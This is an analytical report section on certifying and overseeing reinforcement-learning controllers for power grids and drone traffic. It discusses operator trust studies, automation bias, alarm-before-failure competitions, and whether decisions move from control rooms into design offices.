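Both applicants would begin with the intended use. The delivery company could state a maximum number of drones per square kilometre, a maximum wind speed and a maximum position error, and ground its fleet when any limit is exceeded. The TSO can't switch off its grid when conditions leave the approved range, so it needs staff who can take over at any moment. Its range is also harder to describe. The 186-line grid from the 2026 competition has more than a million layouts with up to three lines out of service, before counting busbar arrangements.

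The next item is evidence that the simulator is accurate, and both arguments have serious weaknesses here. The company could fly test drones over empty land and compare their braking, turning and position errors with the simulator's. It would still have to guess how other companies' drones will behave, and their software may change after the approval. The TSO has years of measurements and could check that its simulator reproduces them. But those records show how the grid responded to its operators' decisions, so they contain little about the unusual switching actions that an RL policy might choose. They also contain little about blackouts, which are rare. Small errors in the line data can matter, as the German low-voltage study showed.

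The training record is easier to provide, because developers mostly need to be disciplined about keeping it. It would include the versions of the simulator and the reward, the range of training scenarios, the random starting values, and the policies that the developers rejected. An assessor could use this record to repeat the training and see whether it produces a similar policy. If repeated runs often produce a much worse policy, the original policy's good performance was partly luck.

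Once the policy is in use, its owner has to notice when conditions drift away from the approved ones. Logs should cover the minutes before an error as well as the error, since a bad outcome may follow from a choice made several steps earlier. The Bluebird case study suggests also monitoring the critic's running estimate of future reward, because a sudden drop could warn staff that the policy is likely to perform badly. But the critic was trained in the same simulator, so its estimate may stay high in situations that the simulator gets wrong, and a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean danger. Staff would have to compare the estimates with real outcomes before relying on them.

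Change control is probably a bigger problem for the TSO than for the delivery company, which can keep the same policy until it buys new drones or traffic outgrows the approved limit. A grid keeps changing, so its policy would need retraining much more often. If every version needs a full assessment, the policy will be out of date much of the time. The TSO could retrain less often and accept a weaker policy, or approve a fixed set of automatic tests that each new version must pass. These tests would be practical, but they mostly run in the simulator whose accuracy is in doubt.

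A safety filter could support part of the safety case, since engineers can verify it separately. The FAA wants research on such designs, but it also asks why a backup controller that is guaranteed to be safe shouldn't be used all the time. An applicant would have to show that the learned policy brings a benefit, such as shorter flights or cheaper redispatch, that justifies the extra complexity. In Europe, filters may not reduce the paperwork much, because according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't lower the required level of assurance just because a learned component is one part of a larger system.

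Even with all this evidence, the delivery company would have no accepted standard to apply under. It would have to negotiate the terms with the regulator, as Collins did, for a system that acts on its own and uses a method the draft standard excludes. The TSO, by contrast, could approve its own controller, but no outside body would check its reasoning or tell it how much evidence is enough.

Both applicants would benefit from a trial in which the policy receives live data but its decisions are not carried out. The trial would reveal faulty data feeds, strange proposals and situations outside the training range, without putting anyone at risk. It can't show how the grid or the drones would have responded to the policy's decisions, so the applicants would still need the simulator or a limited trial in which a person approves each action.

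## How do operators decide when software advises or acts?

Most of the published evidence about grid operators who work with new software comes from two control rooms, TenneT's in the Netherlands and Swissgrid's in Switzerland. TenneT's tool does not use RL, and Swissgrid does not mention any RL in its tool. Drone traffic has no human controllers to study, so the nearest evidence for airspace comes from air traffic controllers in simulators.

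### TenneT's operators and a fixed list

GridOptions, TenneT's day-ahead advisory tool, shows operators a short list of switching plans they already know, because a new set every evening would have been too much to absorb. Viebahn and colleagues also consulted operators throughout the design. Operators were used to software that finds problems, and the developers did not assume operators would trust software that also proposes solutions.

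Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Three of them later carried out a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded what they did, and then rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

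| Measure | Operators | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. In the questionnaire, the operators reported little experience with AI tools. They were neutral about relying on them but positive about their potential.

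These are good scores for a tool that people have to use at work, but they show only that operators can navigate it. The study did not measure whether their decisions about the grid improved. It also included no poor advice, so it can't show whether operators would notice any. The workload score comes from three people, two of whom the researchers chose because they had done very well on the first tasks, and nobody tested the tool on a stressful shift.

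Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, opening a substation drawing and looking at the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This is reasonable when the list of actions is fixed, but if it changed often, skipping those steps could let a mistake through.

### Evidence for and against several options

GridOptions is an example of evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. Evaluative AI gives the user several options to weigh, with the evidence for and against each, whereas ordinary decision support gives one recommendation to accept or reject.

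Suppose the forecast shows that a line would reach a loading of 1.08 tomorrow afternoon if another line failed. (The numbers are invented.) A conventional tool might recommend splitting one substation. An operator who dislikes the idea has to look for an alternative alone, and one who accepts it has no particular reason to look for drawbacks. An evaluative tool would show three plans side by side:

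| Plan | Highest loading after a failure | Substations to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the grid as it is | 1.08 | 0 |
| Split one substation | 0.98 | 1 |
| Split two substations | 0.90 | 2 |

An operator who has noticed that the solar forecast was too low all week might choose the third plan for its larger margin. If a maintenance crew is working at the second substation, the second plan is better. Neither fact is in the tool's data, so the operator's knowledge improves the choice.

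Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this approach reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on software. The argument is plausible, but TenneT's user study didn't test it, because the study didn't compare GridOptions with a tool that makes a single recommendation. Comparing options also takes time, which operators have because they use GridOptions the evening before.

Later design work at TenneT takes this limit into account. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, held two sessions in the control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked. Operators' decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. As the moment of operation approaches, the forecast gets better but the time runs out. The researchers therefore propose three ways of working together:

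- **The day before**, the operator compares several weather forecasts, and the software looks for families of plans that suit each one.
- **During the day**, the operator adjusts the software's proposals over several rounds and ends up with a set of plans to use in stages as conditions change.
- **In real time**, after an unexpected outage, the operator tells the software which region to work on and allows it, for example, less than five minutes. The aim is one plan that the operator can carry out immediately.

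Under the greatest time pressure, the design therefore moves back towards a single recommendation. The operator still has some control by limiting the search before it starts. These proposals are based on two sessions and don't show how well operators would perform with them.

### Swissgrid's unused adviser

Before Swissgrid automated its Optimizer, operators hardly used the tool's recommendations. Swissgrid says this was partly because using it took so much time. Staff were also sceptical. They had done the job for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better.

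Swissgrid then brought a team of interns into the control centre to help, which raised the tool's usage rate. Later, the teams involved agreed to try full automation, with management's attention and the shared goal of maximising usage.

The story suggests that even good advice can fail because checking it and carrying it out is extra work. Suppose a recommendation arrives every 15 minutes and takes three minutes to read, check and enter (these numbers are invented too). Handling the recommendations would take up a fifth of the operator's shift. That may be acceptable on a quiet day, but the advice is probably most useful on a busy day, when the operator has the least time for it. Automation removes this extra work because nobody has to approve each order.

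But other explanations fit the same facts. The early recommendations may have been poor, the screen may have been badly designed, or the staff may have preferred their own methods. Swissgrid published the account as a success story and gives no usage rates. Also, if the interns joined the control room partly to get the tool used, higher usage wouldn't show that experienced operators found its advice better than their own judgement.

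### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The European research project MUFASA tested whether air traffic controllers would accept software that solved problems exactly as they did. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports the project's main experiment, with 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland. They averaged two and a half years of experience, and a few were still trainees.

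In the experiment, controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand in short simulated scenarios. Some weeks later they saw the same scenarios again, rotated and with new place names, and an "automated" adviser proposed a solution. Half of the proposals were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solution. No algorithm solved the conflicts, so the experiment used no RL. Controllers had 15 seconds to respond, in a simulator that ran at four times normal speed.

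| Condition | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% |
| Complex traffic | 74.6% |
| Simple traffic | 57.0% |

Controllers clearly preferred their own solutions and responded to them a second faster on average (4.9 seconds against 5.9). They still rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own solutions, and none reported recognising them. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* page lists 61 rejections among 256 replays (23.8%), slightly fewer than the thesis implies.

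A follow-up study by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, examined whether people are prejudiced against machines or just change their minds. It gave 14 Swedish controllers the same conflict four times. Ten of them solved it the same way every time by at least one of four definitions, but they varied in details such as which aircraft to turn. A replay may therefore have been a solution that the controller would no longer have chosen. The study also told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from a colleague and others from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 whatever the source, so this small test found no prejudice against machines in their decisions, although their questionnaires slightly favoured the human adviser.

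The nine trainees in the follow-up accepted 14 of 18 proposals (77.8%) in their own style and 12 of 18 others (66.7%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

In the Shannon experiment, controllers accepted more proposals and tended to decide faster when traffic was complex. Westin suggests that time pressure may have led them to evaluate the advice incompletely. At Swissgrid, busy staff seem to have ignored the advice instead. This may be because a Shannon controller could accept a proposal with one click, while Swissgrid's tool was time-consuming to use. If so, people under pressure tend to do whatever is quickest, and the design of the screen partly determines whether that is accepting the advice or ignoring it.

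The experiment also compared two ways of sharing authority. In some runs, the software carried out a proposal only if the controller approved it. In others, it went ahead after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. Westin detected no difference between them. But controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so the software rarely went ahead without an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about a drone centre where one person watches many flights and may not respond at all.

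### An RL adviser and its explanations

A later project, MAHALO, did include RL. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 experienced controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32 of them. The software advised, and the controllers could accept a proposed heading, change it slightly, or replace it. In Sweden they could also reject it outright.

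The advice came in three kinds. "Personal" advice followed the individual controller's habits. "Group" advice came from a neural network trained by supervised learning on many controllers' solutions. "Optimal" advice came from an RL program that adjusted the settings of MVP, the geometric method, to avoid conflicts while keeping detours short. The researchers had planned to train the personal models too, but they had too little data from each controller, so they worked out each person's habits by hand.

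They also varied how much explanation the screen showed. The simplest version showed only the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The paper reports acceptance as statistical tests on a scale from "accepted unchanged" to "rejected", without acceptance percentages. A clearer measure is how far controllers moved the passing distance away from the one proposed. These are averages for the first of two scenarios, in nautical miles:

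| Place | Personal advice | Group advice | RL advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

Italian controllers changed the RL program's advice least and Swedish controllers changed it most, probably because the advice itself was different. In Italy the program proposed small, early turns that left about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden it acted much later and aimed for about 10.5. Controllers generally responded better when the proposed distance was close to the one they normally used. A label such as "RL" or "optimal" is therefore a poor predictor of acceptance.

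More explanation had no significant overall effect, and the trend was towards less favourable responses. The explanations may still have been useful, because a controller who can see the intended distance can also see when it is wrong for the situation, or just different from their own preference. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people judge advice, whether or not they then accept it. High acceptance is a poor target because an operator who accepts all advice would also accept the mistakes.

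### What happens to people who mostly watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. The person has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. She also pointed out that skills fade without practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

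**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow software, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task, using an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without the aid. When it gave a wrong instruction that contradicted reliable instruments, users followed it about 65% of the time. The gap between people with and without the aid is very large, although the software was not RL and the students were not trained operators.

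Evidence from professionals is less direct. In the Swedish follow-up to MUFASA, the experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, and two participants said they had accepted advice they didn't agree with. The researchers had told everyone, correctly, that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so accepting it was not an error. But the two participants' comments show that a person's approval may add less scrutiny than is assumed in a safety argument.

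**Loss of skill** is harder to measure because it develops slowly. One of the clearer results comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in images during bowel examinations and advise the doctor. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

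Grid operators could face something similar. Swissgrid's staff used to order control energy themselves, and now they check the results of orders that software places. If the autopilot fails on a difficult day, they will have to place the orders by hand, possibly with little recent practice. Swissgrid doesn't report measuring this. Regular manual shifts or simulator training would be an obvious precaution.

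Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose that an assistant should help its users keep learning. Besides explaining itself, it could let them explore a problem, prompt them to contribute ideas, or show them patterns in their past decisions so they notice their biases. This is a sensible response to Bainbridge's problem, but so far it is only part of a design framework.

### An alarm before failure

If nobody can watch a reliable system all day, the software could alert an operator when it is likely to fail. The 2021 L2RPN competition tested this idea in simulation. As in other L2RPN contests, each program controlled the simulated grid in closed loop, but it could also raise an alarm and name which of three areas it predicted trouble in (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

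To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the imaginary operator a limited attention budget $\alpha$. It changes at every five-minute step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the program raises an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. A program can raise three alarms in quick succession but then has to wait about 16 hours to raise another.

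An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid collapsed, and ideally 35 minutes before, to give an operator time to study the problem. The alarm score was 100 if the grid survived and −200 if it collapsed without a valid alarm. For a valid alarm $m$ minutes before the collapse, the published results fit

$$S = 100\left[1 - \left(\frac{m - 35}{25}\right)^2\right]F$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the reported scores match only with it.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead that names the wrong area therefore scores about 43. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and operating costs made up the rest.

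The two best programs each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner combined simulation with a neural network that predicted the effect of switching actions, and the runner-up relied mostly on rules and simulation, so neither was a pure RL policy. Both used actions that an earlier competition winner had learned.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Failed scenarios | 8 | 8 |
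| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 | 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The program gave a valid alarm before about half of all failures, but the scores imply that eight of these nine alarms named the wrong area, so an operator would have started looking in the wrong place. In six of the other seven failures, the program raised an alarm only ten minutes before the collapse, too late to count as valid. These late alarms often came just after the simulated attacker had cut an important line, which no program could have foreseen.

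False alarms are another concern, because an operator who finds that most alarms come to nothing may start to ignore them. At 0.63 alarms a day, the winner must have raised roughly 80 over the whole test, and it gave valid warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have marked real difficulties that the program then solved, and one alarm every day and a half is not a heavy burden.

Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. They paired it with a controller that did nothing and with a capable one, and then improved the rule by simulating likely line losses in advance. The table gives the number of successful alarms in 24 month-long scenarios:

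| Alarm rule | Controller that does nothing | Capable controller |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14 | 10 |
| With simulated line losses | 21 | 13 |

It was harder to design a good alarm for the better controller. Because that controller solves the ordinary problems, an overload no longer means a collapse is coming, and the failures that remain have less obvious causes. This is close to Bainbridge's point about reliable systems. The researchers suggest that a learned alarm might work better than a rule-based one.

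No real operator took part, and nothing happened in the simulation after an alarm. The competition therefore can't show whether a person with 35 minutes' notice could have saved the grid.

AI4REALNET, the European project behind the 2026 competition, is developing the idea further and also supported TenneT's user study. Bessa's *AINETUS* describes the project's software platform, which combines several RL programs with functions that predict when those programs will fail and a screen where operators can adopt or ignore suggestions. The project planned to bring these parts together on a computer at RTE in April 2026. The platform is meant for testing with people, but the paper gives no results from operators. A test of it could include wrong advice and busy shifts, which TenneT's study left out.

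## Does this automate management or move it elsewhere?

Swissgrid's software now orders reserve energy, a task control-room staff used to do, and drone companies' software resolves overlapping flight plans without a person approving each one. In both cases software chooses the next action, but management also includes setting goals, weighing conflicting aims, handling exceptions and answering for the results.

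Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, drew a related distinction in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). A programmed decision comes up so often that an organisation has a set procedure for it. A non-programmed decision has no ready procedure because it is new, poorly structured or unusually important. LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*, a textbook chapter, adds that programmed decisions are fairly easy to teach because someone can lay out the rules and criteria. With RL, nobody has to write down how to make the decision, as long as somebody can score the result.

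Simon was describing a continuum, and he didn't reserve one end of it for people. According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), he predicted that computers would turn many decisions into programmed ones and that people and machines would make the others together. *Development of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Systems for Corporate Management* (2024) recounts that by 1965 he foresaw an "automated executive", with human managers needed only for emotional contact with employees. This prediction was at least premature, since *The Impact of Computers on Management*, a collection from the 1960s, found that computers had changed many routine jobs but had barely affected top managers and had not eliminated middle managers.

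### The case that management is being automated

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most operating decisions are repetitive, and their results are measurable.
2. Machines make such decisions faster and more consistently than people.
3. A person who has to approve every decision ends up approving nearly all of them without real scrutiny.
4. The approver can therefore go.

The first premise is true of ordinary operation. The Jiangsu voltage policy received a similar snapshot of the grid every five minutes, and a formula could score each answer. The premise is much less true of blackouts and mid-air collisions, which are too rare to provide much practice.

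The case for automation is strongest on speed. Swissgrid says its specialists have hardly any time for manual analysis on a busy day and that the real-time complexity is more than people can analyse. The company has reasons to praise its own tool, but the claim is plausible for a market that changes within minutes. The evidence on quality is mixed, since learned controllers still fail quite often to keep large simulated grids running.

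The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support the third premise, though they reject the idea that people will become unnecessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that reviewing every action usually removes most of the benefit of automation. The reviewer then starts approving actions without proper scrutiny, or a less careful competitor wins by skipping the review. In the experiments with air traffic controllers, two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, which fits this view.

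If someone's only task is to accept proposals that they have no time to examine, removing the approval step loses little safety. But this shows that management is being automated only if approving actions was all the managers did.

### The case that decisions move to the design office

The RL policies in the Dallas simulation followed a trade-off between safety and delay that their designers had set in advance. The reward function penalised one step spent 300 m from another drone as heavily as 25 minutes of delay. The same trade-off applied to every flight, whereas a human controller would weigh safety against delay in each conflict, with some idea of what each flight was for.

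People make similar choices for any learned grid controller:

- **The reward** sets how much redispatch is worth paying for to gain spare line capacity.
- **The limits** set which actions a safety filter blocks and how much margin it keeps.
- **The fallback** determines what happens when the filter rejects everything, including which customers lose power first.
- **The scope** covers which substations the controller may switch and when staff must take over.

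Some of these were always planning decisions. Others were made partly by operators on shift, but engineers and managers now make them months earlier. This gives them time to think and lets colleagues review their choices, and the same rule applies at 3 a.m. as at noon. But they don't know what conditions will be like on the day, and one bad choice affects every similar situation until somebody notices. Europe's requirement for certified staff applies to real-time operation, so it doesn't clearly cover an engineer who writes a reward function.

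Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of shift across the economy, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Besides approving actions, control in their sense includes audits before and during use, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and designs that keep actions reversible. They also cite nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools handle the fastest tasks and people control the system as a whole. Power grids already work in much the same way, with protection relays handling the fastest tasks.

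Narayanan developed the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk on how people should adapt their work as AI becomes more capable. His case study is software engineering. He says that writing code was perhaps a third of that work and that AI is shrinking this part, but not the work of deciding what to build and being accountable for what gets released. He also argues that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people. An RL policy that only switches lines is not general-purpose, so even this cautious view allows it to run without people.

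The comparison with software is of little use for predicting what will happen to jobs in the control room, because an operator may spend a much larger part of the day choosing actions than a programmer spends writing code. If so, a small design team could continue the work of management while most of the people who used to do it leave.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, raises a more basic objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, but it doubts that AI will stay there and sees no reason why the limit of what is possible should be at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The group replies that people with more talent or better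 tools keep surpassing exceptional people, and that forecasting has improved a lot since the 1980s, so today's best performance is probably not the limit.

The objection is weak against a frozen policy that can only choose among 91 headings. It matters more for the design office, because AI can do some of the design. *Eureka* (2023) used a language model to write reward functions for 29 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, and these outperformed human experts' reward functions on 83% of the tasks. People still described each task and supplied a measure of success, so they kept the choice of goal but lost much of the skilled work that the design-office argument assigns to them.

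### Three decisions

Both arguments are easier to judge on particular decisions. Drones need two rows in the table, because the answers change after take-off.

| Decision | Software involved | Who sets the trade-off? | Who can intervene in time? | Who is accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating reserve energy | Swissgrid's autopilot: no RL named, acts, in service | Swissgrid's managers and developers, within market rules | Control-room operators, if they notice a problem within minutes | Swissgrid |
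| Splitting a busbar during an outage | Advisory tools without RL in service; RL that acts only in simulation | The operator; with an RL policy that acts, whoever sets its reward | The operator, if the overload allows several minutes | The TSO |
| Choosing which fleet waits before take-off | Fixed rules, act, in service | In the EU, the regulation | The companies, before departure | Each company for its own flights |
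| Choosing which drone gives way in flight | RL that acts, only in simulation | Each company's developers | Mostly software; a person only if already watching | Each drone's operator |

**Reserve energy** is where the case for automation does best. The decision comes up all day, and its cost is easy to measure. It still contains a judgement that no forecast can supply. Suppose an unnecessary megawatt costs $c_o$ and being a megawatt short costs $c_u$. If $P$ is the chance of still being short, one more megawatt is worth ordering as long as its expected saving, $P\,c_u$, is greater than its expected waste, $(1-P)\,c_o$. The two are equal when

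$$P = \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_u}$$

Suppose an unnecessary megawatt costs €50 and a missing one costs €150. The software should then accept a 25% chance of ordering too little. If it forecasts a shortage of 120 MW, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 40 MW, it orders 147 MW. If managers become more worried about using up the automatic reserve before an emergency and raise the cost of a missing megawatt to €950, the acceptable chance drops to 5% and the same forecast leads to an order of 186 MW.

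Either order is correct under its own cost assumptions. Swissgrid hasn't published its formula, but its policy of using manual reserve first is a judgement about such costs. An operator who placed orders by hand could be more careful on a stormy evening. With the autopilot, either the settings must already include that caution or the operator must step in. Swissgrid doesn't explain how operators would override an order.

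Splitting a busbar involves more exceptions. Suppose a line has tripped and another has a loading of 1.10. One split would reduce that to 0.90 but leave a hospital with a single supply line. Another would reduce it to 0.98 and keep both of the hospital's lines. On most days the first might be better, because it leaves more margin on the overloaded line. But if the operator has just learned by phone that the hospital's backup generator is under repair, the second is clearly better. A policy that observes only flows, loads and switch positions would choose the same split in both cases. Engineers could add the generator's status to its data, but they would first have to anticipate the need for it.

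At TenneT, the operator still makes this judgement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three ways to share control and place GridOptions in the one where software suggests plans and a person carries them out. Even in the most automated of the three, the operator decides which automatic functions to combine for a task and must be able to take back control in finer steps if one of them fails.

If a line will trip in two minutes, an operator can do little except accept or reject the system's proposal. The TSO remains responsible for the grid's security, but an inquiry may still focus on the person who was at the desk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A TSO that wants to avoid this should record who chose the reward, the limits and the shortlist, as well as who was on shift.

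Choosing who gives way exposes a gap in both arguments. Suppose a conflict between flight plans can be resolved by holding one drone with a prescription for 60 seconds, or three drones with lunches for 25 seconds each. Minimising total delay means holding the prescription, because 60 seconds is less than 75, while minimising the longest single delay means holding the lunches. Under the EU's rule, the plan filed first takes precedence if all the flights have equal priority. People have to agree on which rule to use, though software can then apply it in a fraction of a second.

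In flight there may be no such agreement. In the Dallas simulation, a company using RL had longer flights than a competitor with identical drones and fixed rules. Neither company's designers chose that split, which came from how their separately designed controllers reacted to each other. Each company is responsible for its own drones but not for how the delay is divided between the two fleets. In this case nobody is making that decision, so it hasn't moved to a design office. A regulator or an industry agreement would have to set a rule, and somebody would have to measure whether the fleets follow it.

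### Which limits could better algorithms remove?

RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) anticipated much of this. It argued that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

Speed, search and forecasting are the technical problems here, and all three can be improved a lot. A faster search could check thousands of busbar arrangements against every possible line loss before an overload trips any equipment. Better forecasts would also reduce the money at stake in some disagreements. If the error in the reserve example were half as large, the two orders would be 133 MW and 153 MW, so the cautious and thrifty managers would still disagree, but by about 20 MW instead of 39 MW.

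People can accept the same forecast and still disagree about priorities. In an account of its work on AI and the grid, RAND describes a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings cut average costs by about 10% and more than doubled energy reserves. (RAND doesn't name RL as the method.) These are large gains, but an average doesn't show who was made worse off. RAND also warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if this improved the grid's performance. A designer could add a fairness term to the objective, but would then have to decide how much grid performance to give up for it. People in older homes might well weight fairness differently from people in new ones.

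Improving the software doesn't change who is legally responsible for it. A software controller can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so the law has to name a person or an organisation. Legislators could move responsibility from the transmission system operator to the company that trained the policy. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that human approval alone doesn't make an AI-assisted decision a good one, and that when analysis is easier to produce, it can become more important to decide what deserves attention and to check that the analysis addresses the right problem.

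The inability to handle events that nobody specified is the least certain of these limits. More varied training might help a policy handle a combination of faults that no one listed. A more general AI system with access to the control room's messages might even detect the hospital's broken generator. That would be a real advance, but the system would still need priorities for what to protect when it can't protect everything, and its designers may not have provided them for a new situation.

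### People fail in new situations too

Human operators also do badly in events they haven't seen before, which weakens this argument for human control. In August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators didn't realise this for more than an hour, while important lines tripped. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The accident was partly a software failure, but the operators were supposed to protect against such failures.

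Since human operators and learned policies are both imperfect, a useful test would put experienced operators and a learned policy through the same unfamiliar emergencies on a training simulator, first separately and then together. It should measure how often failures happen and how far each one spreads. One operator's mistake usually affects one control room, whereas a flaw in a policy that flies 10,000 drones affects all of them. The criticism of human foresight also applies to the policy's designers, who have to imagine the emergency before it happens.

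It is sometimes right to take a decision away from the person on duty. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had received an instruction to climb from the collision-avoidance system TCAS and an instruction to descend from a controller who was working alone. They followed the controller. ICAO later made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. With that rule, people chose to give a machine the final decision in the last seconds before a possible collision.
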